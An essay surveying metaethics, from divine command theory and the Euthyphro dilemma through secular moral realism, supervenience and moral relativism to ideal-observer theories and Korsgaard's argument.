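Kremers uses an idea from the philosophy of language to try to explain why people reject the claim that if God commanded something horrible, it would be obligatory. If someone asks where to buy petrol and you say there is a garage nearby, you suggest that the garage sells petrol, although you haven't said so. Similarly, Kremers thinks that talk of God commanding something horrible suggests a being like God who is not morally perfect, and that people reject the original claim because they confuse it with the false claim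 that this being's horrible commands would be obligatory. But Choo points out that the critics say explicitly that they mean a perfect God. They could even add that they don't mean anyone less than perfect, and they would still think the claim was false.

Choo suggests that Kremers might be right about the psychology but wrong about the language. It seems quite likely that people who try to imagine a perfectly loving being ordering the torture of children instead imagine one who isn't perfectly loving. Intuitions about impossible situations are fairly weak evidence anyway, so they probably don't settle whether obligations depend on God.

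Richard Davis and Paul Franks appealed to *theistic activism*, the view that nothing would exist without God, to argue that a divine command theorist can deny the counterpossible. In *'Terrible' divine commands revisited* (2015), Morriston replied that this view doesn't have the dramatic consequences they claim. Choo's 2024 response to the critics does not assume vacuism.

Another dispute, also still active in 2024, is about whether a being other than God could create obligations. If the power to do so is part of being all-powerful, any possible all-powerful being would have it, including a cruel one. Flannagan denies that another being could have this power, because the theory says that obligations consist in *God's* commands, which nobody else can issue. Critics answer that if one agent's acts can constitute obligations, another agent's might too. Adams could say that a cruel being's commands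 lack the love that gives God's commands their force, and many theists would deny that such a being is possible.

*Impossible Commands* answers the objection by arguing that God can't command anything horrible because doing so would entail a contradiction, not because he is too kind or lacks the power. The argument can start from the critics' own premises. If God commanded the ritual, it would be obligatory. It can't be obligatory, so God can't command it. The reasoning is valid, but a critic will ask *why* the ritual can't be obligatory. If the answer is that it would be horrible for the children, then their suffering limits what could be a duty before God says anything.

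### Depending on God without being up to God

The word "arbitrary" suggests that God could have chosen differently. In a 1980 lecture, *Does God Have a Nature?*, Alvin Plantinga suggested that something could depend on God without being under God's control. Leibniz thought this about eternal truths, which he located in God's understanding rather than his will. If moral truths are similar, morality might depend on God even though God never chose what is good and couldn't change it.

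In *Does the Euthyphro Decisively Refute Theistic Metaethics?* (Secular Outpost, November 2026), Jeffery Jay Lowder uses Plantinga's distinction to argue that the Euthyphro dilemma refutes less than people think. In the usual version, both horns are about God's commands. If God commands an act because it is already obligatory, the command didn't make it obligatory. But the obligation could still depend on God in some other way. For example, the act might be obligatory because of human nature, which God created.

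So the dilemma can refute a theory about God's commands without refuting every theory on which morality depends on God, though people often use it against all such theories. *Divine Commands and Moral Imperatives* (2026), for example, presents the puzzle as a choice between God arbitrarily deciding morality and morality being independent of God. Plantinga's distinction leaves room for a view on which neither is true.

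Lowder also says that the two horns don't contradict each other, because no law of logic prevents p from being true because of q while q is true because of p. A reader commented that accepting both would make the explanation circular. If love is good because it is part of God's nature, and part of God's nature because it is good, we never find out why it is good. The reader is right. Logic alone may not forbid circular explanations, but they don't explain anything, just as a dictionary that defines "large" as "big" and "big" as "large" doesn't help someone who knows neither word. So nobody should accept both horns about the same moral status and the same relation to God. Lowder's main conclusion still stands, however, because it needs only the possibility that God explains morality in a way the dilemma doesn't mention.

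Alston's way of accepting both horns of the Euthyphro dilemma also still works. He can say that God commands us to love one another because it is good, and that we ought to do so because God commands it. This isn't circular, because goodness explains the command and the command explains the obligation.

The circle is a greater threat to people who think that God's nature makes things good. If they say that love is good because God is loving, they can't also say that God is loving because love is good. Plantinga's distinction answers the charge that goodness is a whim, because God didn't choose his own nature. But it doesn't answer Morriston's question of why compassion should need a compassionate God in order to be good. Adams reports a similar doubt from Martha Nussbaum in his *Responses* (2002) to critics. She suspects that his transcendent Good matters less to ethics than it seems to,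 because she agrees with him about so much of ethics without relying on it.

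## Can there be moral facts that neither God nor humans made?

Nussbaum agrees with Adams about much of ethics without relying on his transcendent Good, so perhaps moral facts don't need it either. Secular moral realists think moral facts depend on neither this Good nor human opinion. Jonathan Dancy points out in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral realism* (2011) that a bomb doesn't become safe because everyone agrees that it is, and agreement can't make a wrong action right either.

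These secular realists disagree about what kind of facts moral facts are. Suppose a lost child needs help that Ann could give. Anyone could establish this by watching them. *Naturalists* think moral facts are facts of this ordinary kind, although perhaps very complicated ones. *Non-naturalists* think the child's need is only the reason why Ann ought to help, and that it is a further fact that she ought to, which observation alone could not establish.

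### Moore's open question

For a long time, most philosophers thought that G. E. Moore had refuted naturalism in 1903. His argument can be illustrated with the theory that "good" means "pleasant". If that theory were true, asking whether a pleasant thing is good would just be asking whether a pleasant thing is pleasant, which has an obvious answer. But if we learn that a torturer enjoys his work, we can sensibly wonder whether his pleasure is good without wondering whether it is pleasant, so the two words don't mean the same thing.

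Moore thought this test would defeat any definition of "good" in natural terms. He also applied it to the definition "what we desire to desire". Someone who hates exercise might wish they liked it, but they can still ask whether liking it would be good.

Moore thought that people who believe pleasure is the only good thing have to argue for it, and can't prove it by defining "good" as "pleasant". If one person defines "good" as "pleasant" and another defines it as "desired", neither can show that the other is wrong about what is good, because they mean different things by the word. Moore wasn't denying that pleasure is good, or even that it might be the only good thing.

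Moore concluded that goodness is a simple property that isn't part of the natural world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* describes an influential objection from the 1970s that his argument shows at most that two *concepts* are different. "Is water H2O?" is also an open question to someone who knows only what the words mean, yet the answer is yes. Adams used this point to defend divine commands, and naturalists use it to argue that goodness could turn out to be a natural property even though the word's definition doesn't say so.

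Other naturalists still hope to define "good" in natural terms. They point out that a correct definition may not be obvious, even to people who use the word well, so a question can seem open when it isn't. Either way, Moore's argument doesn't rule out naturalism. But naturalists still need to say which natural property goodness is, and the comparison with water doesn't help them do that.

### What Lonnie would want for himself

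Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives one of the most detailed answers. Railton says that we believe in an external world because it explains our experience, and that we need the same kind of reason to believe in moral facts. Moral facts must hold whether or not we think they do, and they must affect us, so that we have some chance of noticing when we are wrong.

Railton starts with what is good for a particular person, leaving morality aside. Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete information about himself and his circumstances and no failures of reasoning. He asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place, and the answer is clear fluids. What Lonnie-Plus wants for himself doesn't matter here because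 his situation is different. For instance, he doesn't want more information, since he already has all of it. According to Railton, what is good for someone is roughly what they would want themselves to seek if they had full information and reasoned without error.

Facts about what is good for people explain things that their beliefs don't. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, happens to want clear fluids and soon feels better, while Lonnie drinks his milk and feels worse. Later, Lonnie buys some 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and he recovers. After a few more trips like this, he starts to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. His wants now match his interests more closely, although he may never find out why the drinks help.

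Railton gets from here to morality by taking what he calls a social point of view. He holds that something is morally right to the extent that someone with full and vivid information, who counted the interests of everyone affected equally, would rationally approve of it. This is a kind of consequentialism, the view that rightness depends on results, so not everyone will accept it.

Facts about rightness can then explain events too. We might say that a roof collapsed because the rafters ought to have been thicker, where "ought" is shorthand for a fact about what it takes to hold up snow. Railton thinks a society that ignores some group's interests is similarly prone to alienation and unrest, even if everyone in it believes it is just, and that the unrest pushes it to take more people's interests into account. He expects societies to settle early on rules against violence, theft and promise-breaking,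 since almost anyone can harm their neighbours in these ways. He expects rules against slavery or caste to take longer, because the people they protect have less power.

Railton doesn't think progress is inevitable. He points out that plantation slavery in the New World appeared late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. He also calls his account of history sketchy and one-sided, which is fair. Unrest isn't a very reliable sign of injustice, because people losing unfair privileges can also cause a lot of it.

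Railton argues that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, so their value doesn't depend on Lonnie-Plus's stance. Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them *because* they are good for him. Similarly, a perfectly informed physicist would expect a lump of uranium to decay at a certain rate because of the laws of physics, but that expectation doesn't explain the decay.

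This reply works well for drinks, which are good for Lonnie as a means to health, but it is less convincing for things that are good for him in themselves. Suppose that Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to have close friends for their own sake, and that Tad-Plus would rather Tad lived alone. Railton can say that Lonnie and Tad have different constitutions, but the relevant difference seems to be in what each is disposed to want. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, also focuses on intrinsic goods and argues that it will be hard for the analysis to achieve all its goals.

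Railton himself acknowledges another limitation. David Hume described a "sensible knave" who cheats whenever it pays. The knave can agree that cheating is unjust and ask what that has to do with him, and Railton accepts that he may have no reason to stop. Railton calls morality "objective without being cosmic". The knave is acting wrongly whatever he wants, though whether he has any reason to care depends on his desires.

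### Moral Twin Earth

If moral facts are natural facts, moral words must refer to natural properties. Richard Boyd, another naturalist, thinks they do this in much the same way as "water" does. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the lakes and taps is a chemical called XYZ instead of H2O. When people there say "water", they are talking about XYZ, because that is the stuff they have been in contact with. If we say that a glass of H2O contains water and they say that it doesn't contain "water", we aren't disagreeing.

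Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons object that moral words don't work this way. Väyrynen retells their example in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*. Suppose that our use of "good" on Earth is regulated by whether something maximises happiness. People on Moral Twin Earth also use "good" to decide what to do and to praise and blame each other, but their use is regulated by Kant's test of whether everyone could act in the same way. We say that it would be good to kill an innocent person to save many others, and they say that it wouldn't. If "good" worked like "water", we could both be right, each about a different property. But it seems clear that we are disagreeing about the same thing.

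Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, conclude that naturalists set out to defend objective morality but end up as relativists. They imagine humans and Martians who meet, learn each other's languages and begin to trade. The humans and Martians would surely also argue about morality, and it would be odd to tell them that they were just using words differently. The same problem arises between humans. Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick both considered very carefully whether governments may fund schools and welfare. Putnam thought they may, and Nozick thought this was morally impermissible. If no further reflection would have made them agree, Boyd's theory seems to imply that they meant different things by "wrong".

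Horgan and Timmons raise a similar problem for Railton's later proposal that we identify the natural property a moral word refers to by writing a job description for it. If the job description includes a particular moral theory, people who hold another theory aren't talking about the same property. If it includes only platitudes, such as that right acts tend to contribute to human flourishing, too many properties fit it.

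Väyrynen replies that critics overlook a condition in Boyd's theory. For "good" to refer to a property, people must be able to find out about it, so that their claims about what is good tend to get closer to the truth about it over time. So it matters whether Earth and Moral Twin Earth would eventually agree if both kept reasoning. If they would, they were probably talking about the same property all along, and Boyd can say so. If they would never agree, even without any bias, something else must be different. One planet might have started from badly mistaken beliefs, used unreliable methods, or used "good" for another purpose. In that case, Väyrynen argues, it is no longer clear that they are talking about the same thing.

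This is a good reply in the case of other planets, since nobody should have much confidence in their intuitions about them. It is less convincing in the case of Putnam and Nozick, who would still seem to have disagreed about welfare even if one of them was reasoning badly in a way that nothing could ever correct.

David Merli's *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) offers naturalists three further replies, one of which is to become expressivists about the last "ought" before action. People on the two planets could then say true things about different properties and still disagree about what to do. This preserves the disagreement but creates a serious problem for a realist, because there would be no fact about who was right when someone has to decide.

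### What deliberation needs

Non-naturalists think there are facts about what people ought to do, and that these are not natural facts. Derek Parfit gives the example of a man in a burning hotel who can survive only by jumping into a canal. It is a natural fact that jumping would save the man's life, and another that he would choose to jump if he were fully informed. Parfit thinks neither is the same as the fact that the man *ought* to jump, because facts about what would happen and facts about what to do are too different to be identical.

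Naturalists can answer that heat and molecular motion must once have seemed too different to be identical, yet they are the same thing. So non-naturalists need a positive reason to believe in these extra facts. David Enoch developed the best-known recent argument in his dissertation, *An argument for robust metanormative realism* (2003), which defends objective normative truths that we "discover rather than create or construct".

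Physicists believe in electrons because they can't explain what they observe without them. Enoch accepts that we may be able to explain everything that happens without moral truths. But in *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, he argues that explanation isn't the only thing we can't give up. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If we can't rationally give up some project, and the project needs something to exist, then we are justified in believing that it exists.
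2. We can't rationally give up deliberating about what to do.
3. Deliberation needs normative truths that don't reduce to natural ones.
4. So we are justified in believing in such truths.

The third step depends on what it is like to make a decision. When we take one of two identical tins of soup from a shelf, we just pick. Choosing between two careers is different, because we are trying to get the answer right. We might ask which career we want more, but then we can ask whether to go by what we want. Enoch thinks we are looking for an answer that our choice doesn't create. If we came to believe there was no such answer, we could still pick, but we could no longer sincerely deliberate.

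The first step is the most controversial. Electrons explain our observations, so the observations are evidence for them. But our needing something in order to deliberate doesn't look like evidence that it exists. Perhaps we can't deliberate without believing we have free will, but we might not have it. Enoch replies that we trust explanations only because explaining things, like deliberating, is a project we can't give up, so the two kinds of indispensability are on a par. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, disputes this analogy. Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, thinks Enoch's argument makes justified belief too much a matter of what is useful, and tries to repair the argument by claiming that creatures like us need to believe in normative facts to inquire successfully.

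Enoch also argues from impartiality. If Ann wants Thai food and Ben wants Italian, they should toss a coin or take turns. If Ben wants to go to a dogfight and Ann thinks it would be cruel, she shouldn't settle for a coin toss. But if moral judgements were only preferences, it seems she should. A review of Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answers that being impartial means treating everyone as mattering, which doesn't mean giving weight to all their preferences, since some tastes are offensive and deserve little or none. That explains why Ann may refuse the coin toss, but it helps the opponents of realism only if they can say what makes a taste offensive without appealing to a moral fact.

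### Do such truths add anything strange to the world?

Many people's first reaction to the idea of non-natural moral facts is that no such facts could exist. J. L. Mackie made this into a famous argument against moral realism. Enoch accepts that believing in these facts adds to our account of what exists, and he thinks the addition is justified. Parfit and T. M. Scanlon deny that it adds anything.

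Parfit compares moral truths to mathematical ones. There are infinitely many prime numbers, and this is as true as anything can be. But numbers aren't located anywhere, and we can accept the proof without imagining a ghostly realm that contains them. Parfit thinks the badness of suffering is similar. It is true that we have reason to prevent suffering, but this truth doesn't require the world to contain an additional object or force.

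In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), Scanlon argues that subjects like mathematics, physics and morality each have their own standards for settling what is true. A mathematician who wants to know whether there is a prime between 24 and 30 doesn't need to consult a physicist. But a subject's claims also mustn't conflict with those of other subjects. Belief in witches fails this test because witches are supposed to make cows fall ill, a claim about causes that science can check. Scanlon thinks that claims about reasons pass it because they don't compete with scientific explanations of events.

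It is hard to tell whether this view differs from Enoch's in substance or only in tone. Critics also worry that Scanlon's standard for existence is too easy to meet. Someone could invent "counter-reasons", with their own consistent standards, that count in favor of doing the opposite of what people have reason to do. These wouldn't conflict with science either.

Timothy Williamson has recently defended moral realism without relying on any special account of morality. In a draft chapter, *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021), he explains that he came to the subject as an outsider who thought the objections to moral realism were much weaker than people usually think. In *Good as usual* (2025), he argues that norms and values are much like other features of reality and that we can know about them in similar ways.

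Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, agrees that realism of this sort is "cheap", but doubts that it gives realists what they wanted. He imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows everything about both planets' moral properties. She knows that she ought to kill one person to save five, and that she ought-twin not to, where "ought-twin" is the other planet's word. Telling her that she *ought* to do what she ought to do doesn't settle which to go by, because it is equally true that she ought-twin to do what she ought-twin to do. Clarke-Doane calls this a new open question. It points to a gap between *any* facts and what to do, in addition to the one Moore found between natural facts and what is good.

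Realists might say that "ought" refers to a deeper or more natural property than "ought-twin". Clarke-Doane borrows a reply from Matti Eklund. If two communities like different foods, and one community's word "tasty" happens to match a neat chemical category, it doesn't follow that this community has better taste.

Part of this puzzle may be easy to answer, because no fact can make a decision for us, just as no amount of evidence can form a belief for us, and realists never needed to deny that. Someone who knows what she ought to do, all things considered, and still asks whether to do it seems to have nothing left to find out. But Clarke-Doane's argument is still a problem for Enoch. If we could know all the normative truths and still wonder what to do, it is less obvious that we need them to deliberate. Clarke-Doane adds that we often seem to manage without them. To decide to rescue a drowning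 child, we need to know that he is drowning and that we can reach him, but not that rescuing him would be good. This is more plausible for rescuing a child than for choosing a career, since people do wonder which career they ought to choose.

### Why moral facts can't vary on their own

Suppose two nurses each lie to a patient about a diagnosis. If the two cases are alike in every other way, including the nurses' motives and the consequences, then either both nurses acted wrongly or neither did. If only one did wrong, there must be some further difference, such as that only one patient had asked for the truth. Philosophers say that the moral *supervenes* on the non-moral, meaning there can be no moral difference without some other difference. Nearly everyone accepts this, including people who agree about little else in ethics.

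Non-naturalists have a problem if certain natural facts make it impossible for an act not to be wrong. They say that being wrong is a different property from being a cruel lie, or any other natural property. But when two things are distinct, one can usually occur without the other. A struck match lights, but we can imagine a world in which it doesn't. If someone told us that a house with seven windows must have a blue door, we would want to know why. There should likewise be some explanation of why an act with certain natural properties must be wrong.

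In *Troubles on moral twin earth* (1992), Horgan and Timmons use this demand to revive Mackie's charge that moral facts would be strange. They argue that supervenience relations should always have an explanation, and that we can explain how mental facts supervene on physical facts. Naturalists can easily explain moral supervenience. If rightness is identical to a certain natural property, then two acts can't differ in rightness without a natural difference, just as two glasses can't contain different amounts of water without containing different amounts of H2O. The demand for an explanation is probably the hardest objection to non-naturalism, and the best reason to accept naturalism despite its difficulties.

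Scanlon thinks there is less to explain than there seems to be. "Ann ought to take this pill" depends partly on facts about Ann, such as that she is ill and that the pill would cure her. It also depends on a purely normative truth, that people have reason to take what will cure them. Purely normative truths are the same in every possible world, which is why the moral facts about particular cases vary only when the ordinary facts do. But a critic will ask why the purely normative truths couldn't have been different.

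In 2014, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau gave one answer, arguing that there are *moral fixed points*, moral claims that any system of rules must include to count as a morality for beings like us. Examples are that it is wrong, at least other things being equal, to kill people for fun, and that there is some reason to help people in distress when it is very easy to do so. They think these claims are conceptual truths, like the claim that bachelors are unmarried. On their view, someone who sees nothing even slightly wrong with recreational killing hasn't fully grasped what wrongness is. If they are right, why such killing must be wrong is no more mysterious than why bachelors must be unmarried.

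Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think humans grasp concepts rather than invent them. On their view, concepts exist regardless of the words people use, so conceptual truths don't depend on human stances. If they are right, treating moral truths as conceptual doesn't let humans decide what is moral by defining words.

It is harder to see how a concept could guarantee that anything is wrong. It is a conceptual truth that witches have magical powers, yet there are no witches. Similarly, an error theorist can accept that killing for fun is wrong if anything is, but hold that nothing is wrong. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reply that the fixed points are unconditional, so it is a conceptual truth that killing for fun is wrong, not just that it is wrong if anything is. Killing for fun may well be wrong, but an error theorist who denies it doesn't seem confused in the way that someone looking for a married bachelor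 would be. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau rightly answer that a conceptual truth need not be obvious, but this makes it harder to tell which claims are conceptual truths.

In his more recent work, Cuneo appeals to essences instead, and argues that we can explain fundamental moral facts by what it is to be a certain kind of thing. A square can't have five sides because of what it is to be a square, and nobody asks for a further explanation. If it is part of what wrongness is that torturing people for fun is wrong, then its being wrong doesn't depend on anyone's stance. This would also explain why such torture is necessarily wrong. Whether people find the explanation satisfying will depend on whether they already thought wrongness had such a nature.

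### Facts without foundations

Erik Wielenberg, who argued against Adams that obligation doesn't need divine commands, thinks explanations eventually have to stop. He believes in *basic ethical facts*, such as that pain is bad in itself. In his view, these are necessary truths that nothing else explains or makes true. They explain other moral facts, for instance that it is wrong to kick a dog.

Theists often ask where such facts could have come from. Wielenberg answers that basic ethical facts don't come from anywhere, and that most theists already believe the same about God. They hold that God exists necessarily, that nothing made him, and that he doesn't rest on any foundation outside himself. So, he argues, they can't object to the very idea of something like this.

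The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the two views are equally good. A theist can say that one unexplained God is simpler than a long list of unexplained moral facts. Many theists also think that God's existence explains itself, or would if we understood God's nature better, and nobody says that about the badness of pain. But theists who explain morality by God's nature seem to need a basic ethical fact of their own. Alston said that explanations can stop at God as well as at a principle, so he, like Wielenberg, was asking us to accept something without further explanation.

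The comparison also helps with supervenience, but only up to a point. Wielenberg takes it as a basic fact that an experience can't be painful without being bad in that respect, so he accepts an unexplained link between two distinct properties. Divine command theorists who think that God's commands and our duties are distinct have to accept something similar. But those who think that duties *are* commands, as Adams does, have an explanation, and so do naturalists. Non-naturalists can reasonably reply that they are more certain that agony is bad than that every necessary truth has an explanation.

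### A theist who agrees

A person can consistently believe in God and accept this kind of realism. Richard Swinburne, a prominent Christian philosopher, thinks the most fundamental moral truths would hold whether or not God existed.

Swinburne reaches this conclusion from supervenience. It is wrong to bomb a particular city partly because of facts that could have been otherwise, such as that people live there. But once the description of the act includes all such facts, nothing could change whether an act of that description is wrong. So every moral truth that could have been different depends on one that couldn't. If those underlying truths are necessary, they hold in any possible situation, including one without God, and even God couldn't change them. Swinburne doesn't think this makes God any less powerful, because he thinks being all-powerful doesn't include the ability to do what is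 logically impossible.

A theist who wants God to be the source of everything can resist the last part of this argument. A truth might be necessary and still depend on God, if God also exists necessarily. Leibniz held this view of eternal truths. Swinburne disagrees because he thinks God's existence isn't logically necessary, so he can't make necessary truths depend on it.

On Swinburne's view, God still makes a large difference to what people ought to do. He thinks it is a necessary moral truth that we owe gratitude to our benefactors, and that those who have given us a great deal can have some right to tell us what to do. Children have such duties to the parents who brought them up. If God made us and keeps us alive, we owe God far more than we owe our parents, and God can give us duties we would not otherwise have, such as a duty to worship on a particular day. Cudworth similarly said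 that a command binds us only if we already had a duty to obey. An atheist could accept all of Swinburne's necessary moral truths, including the one about gratitude, and disagree with him only about whether God exists.

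## If humans make morality, can they be wrong about it?

Swinburne and secular realists agree that a whole society can be wrong about slavery, because the truth about it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. But people can also be wrong about things humans invented. A chess player can misremember how a pawn captures, and a court can misread a statute. So someone who thinks humans make morality can still allow for moral mistakes, and the question is how serious those mistakes can be.

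On the crudest view, each person decides what is right and wrong, so no one can be seriously mistaken about it. A person can go wrong only by misunderstanding what someone did or by misreading their own feelings. More careful views leave more room for error.

### Morality by agreement

In a 1975 paper, republished in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (Harman, 2015), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman compares "wrong" to "big". A dog can be big for a chihuahua but not big for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is big without a comparison. Harman thinks it likewise makes no sense to say that someone acted wrongly except in relation to some agreement. The agreement can be unspoken. People have one if they all intend to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well. The members of an orchestra, for example, have many such understandings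 that they couldn't write down.

Harman's main evidence is that most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help. A doctor should save as many patients as she can, but she may not cut up one patient and use his organs to save five others. This is puzzling if morality comes from sympathy, since five people deserve more sympathy than one. Harman explains it as the result of bargaining. Everyone, rich or poor, benefits if nobody harms anyone. But a strong duty to help would require the rich and powerful to give more help than they received, so they would agree only to a weaker one.

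This is a neat explanation of why duties to help are weak, but it fits the doctor's case less well. Anyone, rich or poor, is more likely to be one of the five patients who need an organ than the one person whose organs are taken, so it isn't obvious that self-interested bargainers would forbid the operation.

Harman limits his relativism to what he calls *inner judgements*, such as that someone ought not to have done something. He thinks these imply that the person had a reason not to do it, and that our reasons come from our own aims. He imagines a contented employee of Murder, Inc., who was raised to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. The man's job is to kill a bank manager, and he would laugh at any moral argument against it. Harman thinks that it would be a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to kill the manager, but that we can still call him a criminal, try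 to stop him, and say that it is terrible that such murders happen.

Harman adds that it sounds too weak to say it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews. He doesn't think this is because the crime was so enormous. If we imagine a Stalin who killed millions reluctantly, believing the alternative was even worse, it sounds more natural to say that he ought not to have done it. But plenty of people would say without hesitation that the killer ought to leave Ortcutt alone, and wouldn't take it back on learning that the killer didn't care.

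On this view, a person can still be wrong about their own duties. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) says a moral demand applies to people who accept it and to people who would accept it if they weren't ignorant of relevant facts, reasoning badly or suffering from a mental defect. So the demand still applies to the killer if he rejects it only because he has never thought it through. Harman believes some professional criminals have made no such mistake.

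A society can be wrong in a similar way. Harman imagines one in which everyone, including the slaves, accepts slavery, although other parts of their agreement imply that nobody should own another person. A myth that the slaves are subhuman hides the conflict. The owners ought to free their slaves, even though nobody there realises it. But Harman also imagines a society whose agreement contains nothing that counts against slavery. We can call that society unjust, he says, but we can't say that its slave owners acted wrongly.

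Harman doubts that many societies could be like that, because treating people differently according to whether they were born free is arbitrary, and people feel some pressure to make their attitudes coherent. He admits that the owners' desires and attachment to the status quo might be stronger than this pressure. But slaves, unlike animals, can organise and threaten to rebel, which may give their owners a reason to accept a new agreement. This is plausible as history but disturbing as an account of right and wrong, because it implies that owners may have no duty to free slaves who are too weak to rebel.

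### What can a reformer say?

A relativist has to say what morality is relative to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes between what people think their moral code requires and what its fundamental standards actually imply. If morality is relative to the fundamental standards, a reformer can be right even when most people in their society are wrong. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, argued this way in 1852 when he praised the principles of the Declaration of Independence and accused the United States of betraying them.

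But some reformers reject their society's fundamental standards. It seems that a relativist must say these reformers are mistaken, at least until their society adopts their standards. A relativist could reply that the true standards are those that reasonable and well-informed members of the society would accept. The encyclopedia's article raises the question of why only members should count. If people's views have authority because those people are reasonable and well informed, the views of reasonable and well-informed foreigners should have it too, and then the theory is no longer about one society.

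Harman's appeal to agreement has its own difficulty, because powerful people can dictate the terms. We normally think that agreements made under threat aren't binding. Harman replies that this principle is itself part of our agreement. On that view, the weak can legitimately complain only if the strong have agreed to a principle that allows it.

People also belong to more than one group. Someone's church might forbid abortion while her country's prevailing standards permit it, and relativism doesn't settle which standards apply to her. It also doesn't require her to tolerate people who disagree, although people often assume it does. If moral claims are true only relative to a society's standards, "people ought to be tolerant" may be false in an intolerant society.

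Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva have argued against Harman that people can't simply invent morality as they can the rules of football, because to negotiate about what is good, they must already have the concept of good and know how to apply it. Boghossian, though a critic of relativism, disagrees in *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention*. He points out that people could establish a norm without saying a word, by punishing those who break it and teaching children to feel angry at them. Even if people did need the concept of wrongness first, he thinks it covers only the role of wrongness in criticism and blame, and leaves open which acts are wrong. He concludes that there are more limits on what could count as football than on which moral norms people could set up.

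Boghossian's argument defends Harman against one objection, but it also means that nothing in the concept of morality prevents a society from adopting appalling rules, so any limits must come from somewhere else.

### More than one true morality

David Wong thinks human nature limits which moralities can be true. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) holds that people developed moralities to help them cooperate and to bring some order to each person's motives. Several moralities can do this well, so there is no single true morality. But many possible moralities would do it badly, and those aren't true for anyone. For example, most people are somewhat self-interested and won't keep cooperating if they get nothing back, so any adequate morality has to include some form of reciprocity.

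Wong contrasts moralities that put family and community first with moralities that put individual rights first. Suppose one country protects a free press as a right, while another restricts the press for the good of the community. Both may value rights and community but rank them differently. According to a review of Wong's earlier book, *Natural Moralities*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the limits set by human nature are too broad to settle which ranking is correct. Wong thinks this accounts for what he calls *moral ambivalence*, when we see that someone we disagree with is being reasonable and become less sure that only we are right.

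On this view, a society can be wrong even about its most fundamental standards, and a reformer can argue this by showing that those standards don't help people cooperate or flourish. Philippa Foot reached a similar position from the opposite starting point. She thought human nature makes some moral claims true for everyone, such as that the Nazis' attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong, but leaves some disagreements without an answer.

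Both views are partly realist, because nobody decided that humans need to cooperate. Kagan's *Answering Moral Skepticism* compares morality to diet. What someone should eat depends on their body, but they can still be wrong about it. Wong's view differs only where human nature doesn't determine the answer and a culture's own priorities do.

Human nature may not rule out as much as Wong needs it to. Slave owners can cooperate well with each other, and some slave societies lasted for centuries. Slavery prevents the slaves from flourishing, but the requirement that an adequate morality let *everyone* flourish looks like a moral principle about whose lives matter, not just a fact about what moralities are for.

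### Ideal observers

We could ask how people would react if they were better judges, instead of asking what their society accepts. David Hume thought that moral judgements come from feelings, but that we have to correct for our own position. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he notes that we may feel more affection for a diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus, a hero of ancient Rome, without concluding that the servant is more admirable. We know that we would admire Brutus more if we were equally close to him, just as we know that a distant tower isn't really small. If I call a man vicious, and not just my enemy, I expect other people to share my view, so I have to consider how his character affects the people around him, whether or not I am one of them.

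Roderick Firth turned this idea into a definition, on which an act is right if any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine everything that everyone involved goes through. The observer feels no special attachment or passion towards any particular person, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out knowledge of moral facts because including it would make the definition circular.

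On Firth's view, an entire society can be badly wrong, since it may be ignorant, biased or unable to imagine what its victims suffer. But two ideal observers might react differently to the same act because one cares more about liberty and the other about loyalty, even if neither is ignorant or biased. Firth's definition makes an act right or wrong only if every ideal observer would react to it the same way, so such disagreements would leave many acts neither right nor wrong.

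We could instead give each person their own observer. In a 1954 study of Hopi ethics, Richard Brandt suggested that "it would be wrong to do X" means roughly that *I* would feel obligated not to do X if I were normal, impartial and fully informed. In Harman's example, Ann says that abortion is wrong, meaning that she would feel obligated not to have one under those conditions, and Beth says that it isn't, meaning that she wouldn't. On this view, both claims could be true, so Ann and Beth don't disagree, although they think they do. Brandt later gave up this analysis.

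### Korsgaard's argument

Christine Korsgaard tries to show that no agent can coherently reject morality, however unusual their feelings are. If she is right, Harman's contented killer is making a mistake by his own standards. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) goes roughly like this:

1. Humans can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. So we need a reason, and having the desire isn't enough.
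2. We find reasons by seeing ourselves in a certain way, for instance as a parent, a teacher or a friend. Korsgaard calls these our *practical identities*.
3. We could give up any one of these identities, but we need to have some, or we would have no reason to do anything.
4. That need doesn't come from being a parent or a teacher. It comes from being human, in the sense of being a creature that needs reasons in order to act.
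5. So if we treat our particular identities as giving us reasons, we are already treating our own humanity as valuable.
6. Reasons are public, in the way that the meanings of words are, so we can't count our own humanity as a reason and other people's as nothing.
7. So anyone who values anything must value humanity in everyone.

On this view, values come from us, because nothing would be valuable if no one valued anything. But people can still be very wrong about them. A slave owner who values his estate is committed to valuing his slaves' humanity, even if he never notices.

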